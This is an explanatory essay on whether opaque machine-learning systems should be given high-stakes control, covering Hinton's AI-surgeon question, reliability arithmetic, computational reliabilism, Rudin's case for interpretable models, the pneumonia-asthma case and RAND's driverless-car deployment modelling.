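# Trusting opaque AI with high-stakes control, and how reliable it must be first

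## Closed boxes, control and reliability: the basic ideas

Machine-learning systems now steer cars, read medical scans and act on computer networks, sometimes without a person approving each step. Their developers can observe the inputs and outputs but usually cannot explain why a given input produced a given output. Engineers call this property opacity, and call a system that has it a black box, or closed-box system. Statistics, ethics and law all bear on whether to give such a system control over something dangerous, and on how rarely it would have to fail first.

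Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies most current AI, posed the problem in a tweet on 20 February 2020. He asked readers to suppose they had cancer and had to choose between "a black box AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works", with a 90% cure rate, and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He asked: "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?"

The AI surgeon was imaginary in 2020 but is less so now. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, reports that AI-trained robots have removed gallbladders without direct human intervention. Hackaday (2025), in *Do You Trust This AI For Your Surgery*, describes a gallbladder robot that can correct its own mistakes but works more slowly than a surgeon, and guesses that such machines might reach patients within a decade.

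Baeza-Yates (2021) points out in *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* ("A misleading dichotomy and an ethical paradox") that Hinton's tweet combines the question of which surgeon a patient would pick with the question of whether the law should forbid one of them, and that a ban would make the choice rhetorical. The tweet also fails to separate what people demand of a machine, whether they are right to demand it, and what would show that a machine meets the demand. Baeza-Yates found that most replies to the tweet opposed the AI surgeon. The replies are some evidence of what people want, though weaker than surveys, and they are not evidence of whether people are right to want it.

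### What a cure rate leaves out

The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied to Hinton that the interesting part was the 10% of patients the AI surgeon fails to cure. If its training data contained too many white men, it might do consistently worse for Black people and women, and then it would matter who "you" are. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay on medical evidence, agrees with her and explains why. To use invented numbers, suppose the AI surgeon cures 95% of the four-fifths of patients who resemble its training data and 70% of the remaining fifth. Its average cure rate is still 90%, but patients in that remaining fifth would have better odds with a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients in both groups.

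The essay argues that the patient needs to know how far the machine's failures overlap with the human's. If the human would not have cured any of the patients the machine fails to cure, the machine is always the better choice. If the two fail with different patients, sorting patients between them works better than using either alone. With Hinton's figures, perfect sorting would cure 90% of patients if the machine's failures all fell within the human's, 98% if the failures were statistically independent, and everyone if no patient defeated both. The human cure rate of 80% is also an average across many surgical teams, some of which may do better than the machine.

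Baeza-Yates reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He would let a typical patient with a straightforward tumour choose the AI surgeon, but would send unusual patients and complex cases to a human surgeon. He also objects that the choice leaves out a third option, a human surgeon with AI support, which he thinks is by far the best. He writes that the AI surgeon should probably be legal, with strict rules on its training data, standard tests for biased results, and warnings about when not to use it, like those on medicines.

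### Written programs and learned models

A conventional program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. If a hospital monitor sounds an alarm whenever blood pressure passes a set limit, a technician can find the line of code that contains the limit and question it. Nobody writes such a line in a neural network. Its makers connect a very large number of simple units, and a number called a parameter sets the strength of each connection. They then run examples through the network, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the parameters until the outputs are right more often. The most powerful systems have trillions of parameters, according to Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*, an essay reprinted from The Conversation. Reading all of them would not help an engineer explain any particular decision.

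In *A recipe to save lives*, an undated University of Toronto article about his efforts to interest doctors in AI, Hinton uses a handwritten digit to explain why software is built this way. He draws a 2 and asks what makes it a 2. If pressed, people name some features, and he can then show them a 2 that has none of them. A programmer cannot write down a rule that nobody can state, but training on enough examples can produce a model that recognises the digit anyway. Hinton adds that radiologists also reach conclusions without knowing exactly how, so opacity is not a fault peculiar to machines. Philosophers dispute whether this similarity makes it reasonable to rely on the machine.

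Anders Søgaard named two parts of a learned model's opacity, training opacity and inference opacity, and *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* adopts his terms. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data led to the model's parameters. Tiny changes in the data, even in the order of the examples, can alter the result. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why the model gives a particular output for a particular input. A patient on the operating table has reason to care about inference opacity. Training opacity should worry whoever approves updates, because after a model passes its tests, retraining may change it in ways that nobody can work out from the new data.

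Complexity is only one way for a system to become a closed box. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, list it alongside two others:

- **Secrecy.** A company or government conceals how the system works. An intensive-care doctor interviewed for *Building a house without foundations*, a 24-country study of AI in intensive care, gave the example of anaesthesia monitors. Patents cover the precise algorithms, the doctor said, and staff "just get a number", though a skilled one can look at the raw brain-wave trace and form an opinion.
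- **Lack of expertise.** The workings are open to inspection, but the user does not have the technical knowledge to follow them.
- **Complexity of the model.** The mathematics of training runs over so many dimensions at once that its product does not match the way people reason, whoever is looking.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, and a patient without expertise can consult someone who has it. Neither remedy helps much with complexity, since the manufacturer's own engineers don't understand the model either. A single product can have all three problems, so a regulator who forces a company to publish its model may find that the model is still too complex to understand.

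### Advice and delegation

A closed box can advise a person, who then decides what to do, or it can be delegated the decision, which then takes effect without a person approving it first. The Scientific American essay takes two terms for this distinction from military policy. A human is "in the loop" when the machine recommends an action and a person must start it, and "on the loop" when the machine can act by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. Adding the case where nobody is watching gives a simple scale of human oversight.

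| Degree of automation | Who starts the action | What can stop an error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice (in the loop) | A person | The person's own judgement, before anything happens | Software marks a suspicious patch on a scan and a radiologist decides |
| Supervised delegation (on the loop) | The machine | A person who notices in time | A car steers itself while a driver stays ready to take over |
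| Full delegation | The machine | Only safeguards built in beforehand | A car with no driver carries passengers |

Hinton's surgeon belongs in one of the lower two rows, and Baeza-Yates's third option would move it to the top row. The gallbladder robot that Hackaday describes belongs in the middle row because people can step in to correct it.

How much error a user will tolerate depends heavily on what the system is used to do. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews by Carrie Cai and co-authors in which some participants wanted a diagnostic system to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to point to suspicious regions of an image, and one of these said "it doesn't have to be very accurate", because the pathologist would make sense of the region anyway. That reasoning doesn't apply to a system that goes on to perform surgery itself.

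The arrangements in these rows are less secure than they look. A doctor who approves every recommendation without reading it is formally in the loop but has in practice delegated the decision. The underlying tendency is what psychologists call automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output when their own information should have led them to reject it. Supervision also fails when decisions come too fast for anyone to intervene, which the Scientific American essay predicts will happen as organisations nest AI systems inside one another.

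### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

People who discuss these systems often ask whether we can "trust" them, but they use the word for both reliance and trust in a stricter sense. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, as a climber does with a rope. Trust, as most philosophers use the term, also involves taking the other party to have good will, or to be answerable for letting you down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the contrast to Annette Baier, who argued in 1986 that trust can be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relied can only be disappointed. On this view, people who constantly monitor and constrain another person rely on that person without trusting them. Delegating control to an AI system under supervision would likewise be a deliberate choice to rely on it without trusting it.

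Trustworthiness is the property of deserving either attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustworthy person must clearly be competent and willing, but whether they must also have the right motive is disputed. Only competence applies to machines without dispute. Some philosophers therefore call trust in AI "conceptual nonsense", a phrase quoted in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026). Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI as something they can trust regardless. In one preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon".

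Their review also distinguishes three things that questionnaires often blend: how trustworthy a system seems, how willing people feel to rely on it, and what they do. All three can differ from how trustworthy the system is. Some people report trusting a system but never use it. In a cross-cultural study, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet the two kinds of advice shifted their judgements by similar amounts. Everett and colleagues count delegation as trusting behaviour, so a survey about attitudes is at best indirect evidence of what people would delegate.

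The Scientific American essay takes a harder line, arguing that trust needs predictability and ethical motivation and that AI has neither. The point about motivation may well be right, but it concerns trust in the rich sense, and a patient choosing a surgeon could settle for reliance. The point about predictability is too simple. A casino cannot predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, but it relies on the wheel because it knows the long-run frequencies. The casino can also count on tomorrow's wheel behaving like today's, which is much harder to establish for a learned model.

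### Measuring failure

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. The error rate is the share of attempts that fail, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. One failure per thousand operations is very different from one per thousand decisions, because a single operation can involve many decisions. Severity is how much harm a failure does. A system that leaves a needless scar in 1% of cases may be preferable to one that kills in 0.1%, so a tolerable error rate has to be set for each kind of error.

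A test for a disease can miss people who are ill or raise false alarms about people who are healthy, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it does each. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. If 100 people in a group of 10,000 have a disease, a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity catches 90 of them and misses 10. It clears 9,405 of the 9,900 healthy people and wrongly flags the other 495. The system is therefore right about 95% of the time, while a program that declared everybody healthy would be right 99% of the time but miss all 100 ill people. About 15% of the 585 people the system flags are ill. It could still be quite useful for advice, because a doctor can examine those 585 people, but if it also started treatment by itself, 495 healthy people would be treated.

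These figures hold only within the system's operating domain, the conditions its makers designed and tested it for. Another doctor in the intensive-care study thought that everybody would be happy with a black box that works, until it stops working or people use it for cases it was never meant for. Baeza-Yates's unusual patient is such a case. This general problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use. A closed box makes it worse because users cannot check whether the model's reasons still apply.

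### How small errors add up

Control usually means a long run of actions, and this changes what counts as a good error rate. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, every step has to succeed, each succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent of one another. The chance of finishing the whole task is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. With 99% reliability per step and 100 steps,

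0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366,

or about 37%. The odds of success fall below even at the 69th step. To find what each step must achieve for the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, take the hundredth root:

0.99^(1/100) ≈ 0.9999.

Each step has to be about 99.99% reliable, which allows one failure in 10,000. When error rates are small, you can approximate the failure rate allowed per step by dividing the rate you can tolerate for the whole task by the number of steps.

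If the operation in Hinton's surgeon example consisted of 100 such steps, the machine's 90% cure rate would correspond to about 99.89% reliability per step, and the human's 80% cure rate to about 99.78%. The machine would make a mistake roughly once in 950 steps and the human once in 450. That difference would be hard to notice in any single step, but over the whole operation it would change the outcome for one patient in ten.

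Real tasks seldom fit the assumptions, most importantly because a system can recover from its errors. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten errors before they do damage, the effective failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. People get through long tasks largely in this way, so a comparison that counts recovery for the surgeon must also count it for the robot.

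The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. If errors cluster in a few tasks and the rest are flawless, a system that is 99% reliable per step could finish as many as 99% of its tasks. Clustering helps in that case, but it is a problem across a fleet of machines. In a fleet of 1,000 identical machines, each might have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail each day, and a repair service can cope. If they all share a flaw that the same conditions trigger everywhere, the average failure rate is the same, but no machines fail on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day.

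## Can one be justified in relying on a system one cannot inspect?

An error rate describes only the cases in which it was measured, but anyone who relies on a system expects the rate to hold in the next case too. If they cannot inspect the system, they cannot base that expectation on how it works. Some philosophers and bioethicists think a good enough track record can justify it instead. Some computer scientists reply that a track record is not enough when lives are at stake, and that people rarely have to rely on one alone.

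### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Few people think those doctors were unreasonable. Bioethicists who defend closed-box systems in medicine argue from such cases roughly as follows:

1. Doctors are sometimes justified in relying on a treatment whose mechanism nobody knows.
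2. Their justification is evidence that the treatment works, ideally from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, so that a difference in outcomes is probably its effect.
3. Researchers can test a closed-box system in the same way.
4. Doctors can therefore be justified in relying on a closed-box system for a task on which it has done well in such tests.

The same bioethicists add that medical explanations have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because a theory of the disease implied that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely. A series of clinical trials then showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because more people in that group were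 getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. If plausible explanations fail this often, a hospital that accepts lower accuracy in exchange for an explanation may miss diagnoses and gain little. Bridges are different because structural engineers understand the relevant forces well enough to calculate what a design will bear.

The first two steps are hard to deny. The claim that researchers can test an opaque system as they test a drug is more doubtful. They can, but they often run an easier test, counting how often the model's outputs match stored records. A drug trial changes patients' treatment and measures the results. Retraining can also change a model after its trial, whereas every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule. Careful defenders of the argument accept most of this. They would approve each system only for the task on which it has passed its tests, try it on data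 from several places, compare it with standard care in a trial that measures patients' health, and keep auditing it afterwards.

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that if AI systems come to surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have a duty, not just permission, to bring their verdicts into line with the systems'. The duty is prima facie, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. Bjerring and Busch add that these systems will often be black boxes.

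### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer a theory, developed for computer simulations, of why a good record should justify belief, which the medical argument leaves unexplained. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a process opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Durán and Formanek take these elements to be the steps of a justification, which a person would have to reach and check one by one. Someone who knows a computer's circuits thoroughly could do that for a program that prints "hello world", but nobody could do it for a large simulation. If justified belief requires checking every step, then scientists are not justified in believing most of what their simulations show.

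Their way out is a version of reliabilism, a theory of justification that they take from Alvin Goldman. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs and few false ones, and a belief that comes from a reliable process is justified. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, while a good cup that a bad machine made by luck does not. Computational reliabilism applies this to computers:

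If a person's belief *p* about a result comes from *m*, and *m* is a reliable computation, then the belief is justified.

Nothing in the formula requires the person to understand *m*. In Goldman's version the person doesn't even need to know that *m* is reliable, which Durán and Formanek find too lax, because it cannot account for the trouble scientists take over testing. They therefore ask for reasons to think a computation reliable, and accept four kinds:

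- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models of the same thing and look for results that all of them share.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which shows how the techniques in the program have fared before.
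- Expert knowledge. Specialists judge whether the assumptions and the results make sense.

Durán and Formanek rate verification and validation as strong and expert knowledge on its own as rather weak, since experts can be idiosyncratic, but they put no numbers on these ratings. Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one modeling individual people and the other whole populations. The two simulations closely matched on when the epidemic would peak, though the population model's estimate of the share of people affected was 5% to 10% higher. Durán and Formanek take the match as good reason to believe the predicted timing.

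Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism to medicine. They imagine dose-AI, a closed-box system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that staff are justified in believing a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable. They also add transparency to the list of indicators. This fits awkwardly with the rest of the paper, which presents the theory as not requiring transparency but later calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. They leave the relation between transparency and computational reliabilism for later work.

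The theory leads to a regress, because the methods that show a system to be reliable must be reliable too. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends. Every theory that requires reasons has some version of this problem, so it hardly counts against closed boxes in particular. A more practical difficulty is that a system is reliable only for some class of cases. Dose-AI might be right 99% of the time for adults and 80% of the time for children. A doctor treating a child with a rare tumour could class the child as a patient, as a child, or as a child with that tumour, and each choice gives a different answer about whether the belief is justified. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it is acute for a closed box because the doctor can't look inside to see which differences between patients matter.

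Durán and Jongsma also distinguish justified belief from justified action. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is at raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the prediction and want to be safe. Durán and Jongsma conclude that people must stay in the loop to weigh such risks, so their theory supports taking advice from an opaque system more directly than it supports letting the system act on its own. A hospital could do some of this weighing in advance by setting a risk level above which treatment starts automatically, but that works only for cases it has foreseen.

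Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear". Durán and Jongsma reply to this and other commentaries in *Response to our reviewers*, where they name two worries that several critics shared: whether reliabilism is a good alternative to transparency, and its status as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

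### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that people who debate how to justify black boxes usually haven't checked whether they need one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy requires sacrificing interpretability. What she calls an interpretable model is usually one that its makers have restricted to a form people can follow, such as a few if-then rules.

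Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that courts in the United States use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model that a learning algorithm produced from public data. That model predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if the person has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two make errors of each kind at similar rates. The longer form also invites mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

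1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

But COMPAS is a closed box because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin herself says that experts designed it and that it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison suggests that courts were paying for complexity they didn't need. It is weaker evidence about learned models that nobody can follow.

Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from disorganized records, some from the 1890s. The algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Performance improved more when the team could read a model, notice that something in the data was wrong, fix it and train again. In 2018 a credit-scoring contest asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, but an interpretable model performed just as well and won a prize.

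Rudin also offers a reason to expect this in general. A finite dataset isn't enough to identify one best model, and many different models will score within a small margin of the best. She calls this group the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. Researchers therefore have reason to look for one, but they may not find it, because the search can be very hard computationally.

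She criticizes the common alternative, which is to keep the black box and build a second model to explain it. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, it could replace the original, so an explanation that can't replace it must be wrong in some cases. Even a correct explanation can be useless. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that a network relied on. When researchers applied it to a photograph of a Siberian husky, the highlighted areas for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost identical.

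Durán and Jongsma object to explanatory models on similar grounds. They argue that a program meant to show how an opaque system works is itself opaque, so it only moves the problem to a second program. This objection doesn't apply to a three-rule list, because the list is the whole model and needs no other program to explain it. They question such models only by asking whether requiring them would defeat the purpose of using AI, and the answer depends on how much accuracy would be lost.

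Rudin proposes a law that would prohibit deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require sellers to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further. It questions whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box and criticizes most practitioners for never trying to build an interpretable model.

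Rudin's rule is hard to object to where accuracy is equal, since it mainly hurts companies that profit from secrecy. But it doesn't help Hinton's patient, who has no interpretable machine to choose. Rudin writes that she has yet to find a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box, but most of the problems she lists involve tables of named quantities such as age, debt or prior arrests. She also describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical examples, such as the head of one species of sparrow. It is about as accurate as the black boxes her group derived it from. However, driving a car and performing an operation are very different tasks from identifying a bird, and she offers no interpretable system for either.

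### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The researchers scored each model by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of records, a neural network scored 0.86, well above the 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature.

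The project was also trying a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the team asked its doctors about the rule, and they thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors considered asthma so dangerous in a pneumonia patient that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

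A model that learned this pattern would score well and could still kill people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die in intensive care and 25% would die at home. If hospitals send all of them to intensive care, the records show

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 0.05,

while the person deciding whom to admit needs to know

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 0.25.

The model learns the lower figure for asthmatics. Its predictions are also accurate on records held back from training, because those asthmatics went to intensive care too. More records from the same hospitals would increase confidence in the model without revealing that the lower figure depends on intensive care.

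The project did not use the neural network, although it was the most accurate model. The researchers could have dealt with asthma, for example by removing that feature from the data, but they worried about what else the network had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, the network might have recommended sending them home. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, asks "what other 'bad patterns' don't we know about". The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

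Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the old data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. Their new model drew a separate risk curve for each feature and added the curves together, along with a few terms for pairs of features. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two less readable methods. The comparison didn't include a neural network, but it supports Rudin's claim for data of this kind. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death, and the team suspected the same cause.

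A randomised trial could also have found the asthma flaw that the doctors found by reading one rule, but not easily. Suppose researchers assign 2,000 patients to the network's admission decisions and 2,000 to doctors' usual decisions, with 100 asthmatics in each group. On the invented figures above, about 5 asthmatics die under usual care, and about 25 die if the network sends them all home. If 220 patients die in the whole usual-care group and the network makes no difference to anyone else, 240 die in its group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in about a third of such trials, so the overall count would not expose the flaw. Comparing only the asthmatics would, but somebody would have to think of asthma, or else check dozens of subgroups and separate the real differences from the accidental ones. By then about 20 patients would have died unnecessarily.

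The researchers could make the trial safer by letting doctors overrule the network. The doctors would then admit the asthmatics and save them, but the trial would show only how the network performs as an adviser, not what happens when doctors can't overrule it.

Defenders of opaque models reply that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, and that its users were about to apply it to a different question. Caruana (2022) partly agrees in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. He calls the original model correct for actuarial uses such as health insurance, but says it needs repair before anyone bases treatment on it. On the defenders' view, anyone who had thought hard about what the death records measured could have seen the danger without inspecting the model. That is true, but the project had doctors available, and the danger still came to light only when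 the rule appeared.

Inspection has limits too. It can expose patterns that clash with what the reader already knows, such as the asthma rule, but a false pattern that sounds sensible would probably go unnoticed, just as the theory behind radical mastectomy was accepted for years. Inspection also can't supply the right answer. Hospitals had not been sending asthmatics home, and starting to do so to collect the data would be unethical, so experts must set the corrected risk by judgement.

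The case is also awkward for computational reliabilism. The network would have passed validation against held-back records. Robustness analysis would have added false confidence, since the readable rules, the logistic regression and the later model all predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. Experts caught the error because they had a readable model to judge, although Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own. Durán and Formanek could fairly answer that proper validation tests a system under the conditions of its intended use. For a system that decides who goes home, that means a trial, with the drawbacks just described.

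### Are people any easier to inspect?

Another defence of opaque systems starts from Hinton's remark that radiologists cannot say exactly how they reach their conclusions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and co-authors worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. This complaint about explanation is separate from the question of whether machines should also have to err less often than people.

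The argument is that people often decide on hunches and find reasons afterwards, and those reasons may have had nothing to do with the decision, yet society still lets them decide. A closed-box system can also offer a record of results and a plausible account after the fact. On this view, if those are enough to justify relying on a surgeon, they should be enough to justify relying on a machine.

A research team quoted in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, similarly warns that society may lose out if it demands more transparency from accurate algorithms than from "less accurate human counterparts that we delude ourselves to understand". The magazine's writer notes that much depends on whether the algorithm really is more accurate, which must be shown separately in hiring, healthcare and every other field.

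The claim that human reasoning is often opaque seems right, but an examiner who cannot see into a learner driver's mind still knows a great deal about it, because the examiner has known many other people. A short test is enough because everyone knows roughly which abilities come together in people, and how those abilities fail when people are tired or drunk. The examiner doesn't need to check, for example, whether the learner can recognise a pedestrian in an unusual hat.

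Two decision-makers can be equally opaque and have equal records, yet an observer may know much more about how one of them will handle a new case. A radiologist who reads a thousand scans correctly has almost certainly been looking at lungs, but a network with an equally good score may have relied on something else. Rudin cites a study by Zech and co-authors in which a network for reading chest X-rays was picking up on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and showed what kind of machine had taken them. Portable machines are often used for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the word may well have helped the network predict correctly.

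People also need a different kind of explanation when a machine fails than when a person does. If a driver brakes suddenly on an empty road and says she thought she saw a child, that usually settles the matter. If a car does the same and its maker reports that the software detected an obstacle, the maker has only restated the fault. Engineers need to know what in the design or training data caused it, so they can fix it and find out whether every other car of that model will do the same. This is a good reason to require that makers be able to investigate failures, but a weaker reason to require that patients receive an explanation before each use.

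Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors can be responsible for their use of closed-box systems, just as they are for their use of MRI scanners, which they don't fully understand either. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists and engineers do understand MRI scanners and a hospital can consult them, but it has no such experts to consult about a complex learned model. The hospital can still be responsible for its decision to use the model, the tests it required beforehand and how closely it monitored the results.

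Requiring a machine to state its reasons simply because a doctor would is a double standard, since much of what doctors say about their reasoning may be no more faithful than a second program's explanation of an opaque system. But wanting more evidence about a machine because one starts out knowing less about it is not a double standard.

### What inspection is worth

If we inspect a system to learn how it will behave in untried cases, then inspection is evidence like any other, and a simple calculation shows when it matters. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that its new scan-reading model relies on a shortcut, such as the word "portable" printed on a scan, that will fail at other hospitals. A good score on more scans from the same hospital doesn't change the 20% estimate if a sound model and a shortcut model are equally likely to achieve it.

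The hospital has two better options. It could test the model at a second hospital with different machines, where a sound model would pass 90% of the time and one that relies on a shortcut would pass 10% of the time. Or it could have experts inspect a readable version of the model, in which they would spot a shortcut 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The figures are invented. The calculation uses Bayes' rule and assumes that the two checks fail independently.

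| What the hospital has learned | Chance that the model relies on a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Good score on its own scans | 20% |
| The same, and experts found no shortcut | 7.0% |
| The same score, and a pass at the second hospital | 2.7% |
| All of these | 0.8% |

A clean inspection cuts the risk by 13 percentage points if there has been no outside test, but by only about 2 points if the system has already passed at the second hospital. If the readable version were noticeably less accurate, the hospital might sensibly accept that loss of accuracy when it had only its own scans to go on, but not after good trials in many hospitals.

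Outside tests are easiest to arrange for common tasks with quick and visible results, such as reading routine scans. They are hardest for rare emergencies, for decisions whose harm takes years to appear, and for systems that may behave differently when tested. In those cases, a system's record is the least reliable guide to what it will do next, but users who cannot inspect the system have little other evidence.

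## Should machines have to err less than people?

It can be reasonable to ask for more evidence about a machine than about a person. But once that evidence is in, requiring the machine to make fewer errors than a person needs a separate justification. The obvious alternative is to give the task to whichever would do less harm.

### The expected-harm rule

Expected harm is the probability of an error multiplied by the cost of that error. The simplest rule is to delegate when

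p(machine error) × cost(machine error) < p(human error) × cost(human error).

If a machine's errors do as much harm as a person's, the machine qualifies by erring even slightly less often. But the harm may well differ. Suppose a surgeon makes a certain mistake in 2% of operations, notices at once, and adds a day to the patient's stay. If a robot notices later, so that its mistakes add four days, it has to make them in fewer than 0.5% of operations. A robot whose mistakes were milder than the surgeon's could make more of them. For a task with several kinds of error, you multiply the rate of each kind by the harm it does and add up the results.

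So the rule already sets a stricter standard for machines whose errors do more damage. The dispute is about whether a machine that meets that standard should have to do even better.

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Death by AI*, thinks people who demand that machines err less than people are mostly comparing new technology with perfection. He asks readers to imagine a city where all taxis have always driven themselves, and where switching to human drivers would kill five more people a year. Anyone who successfully campaigned for the switch would be responsible for those deaths, he argues, so those who keep robot taxis off today's roads bear some responsibility for the extra deaths too. The reversal is a good test of whether people simply prefer the way things are, but it also gives the robots the long record and makes the human drivers the untested newcomers. Some of our reluctance to switch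 in the imagined city could therefore be ordinary caution about the unknown.

### What waiting could cost

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research institute, tried to quantify the harm of a stricter standard. They compared letting consumers use driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

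*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates road deaths for each year with and without driverless cars. The user supplies assumptions about how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, and when driverless cars will arrive and how fast they will spread. The user also chooses how safe driverless cars are at first and later, whether they make people travel more, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. Kalra and Groves stress that the model doesn't predict how fast driverless cars will spread or improve.

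They ran 500 scenarios. Launching early saved more lives in the short term in most of them, and in the long term in all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two:

| | Launch when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
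| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths here, but very few of them depend on the first cars being 10% safer. A cruder calculation shows why. It assumes that 37,000 people a year would die without driverless cars, and that adoption and safety both increase at a constant rate. The early launch saves about 777,000 lives and the late one about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's because the calculation ignores growth in traffic, but the ratio is almost the same. Only about 53,000 of the 777,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. The rest are saved later, when the cars are nearly perfect and many people already use them.

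The result therefore depends on the assumption that cars improve mainly through widespread use. If developers could make them 90% safer by 2025 without selling any, a 2025 launch would save slightly more lives than a 2020 launch (about 799,000 versus 797,000, on the same crude assumptions), because buyers would adopt the better cars faster. Kalra and Groves found this exception but considered it implausible. Groves told Medical Xpress (2017) that nearly perfect cars "may be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment".

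The model also leaves out public anger. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably between just better than average and nearly perfect. If only an early launch risked a backlash that ended the technology for good, it would still save more lives on average, based on RAND's two totals, unless the chance of that backlash were above 47%. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles and stated that he had no influence on the work.

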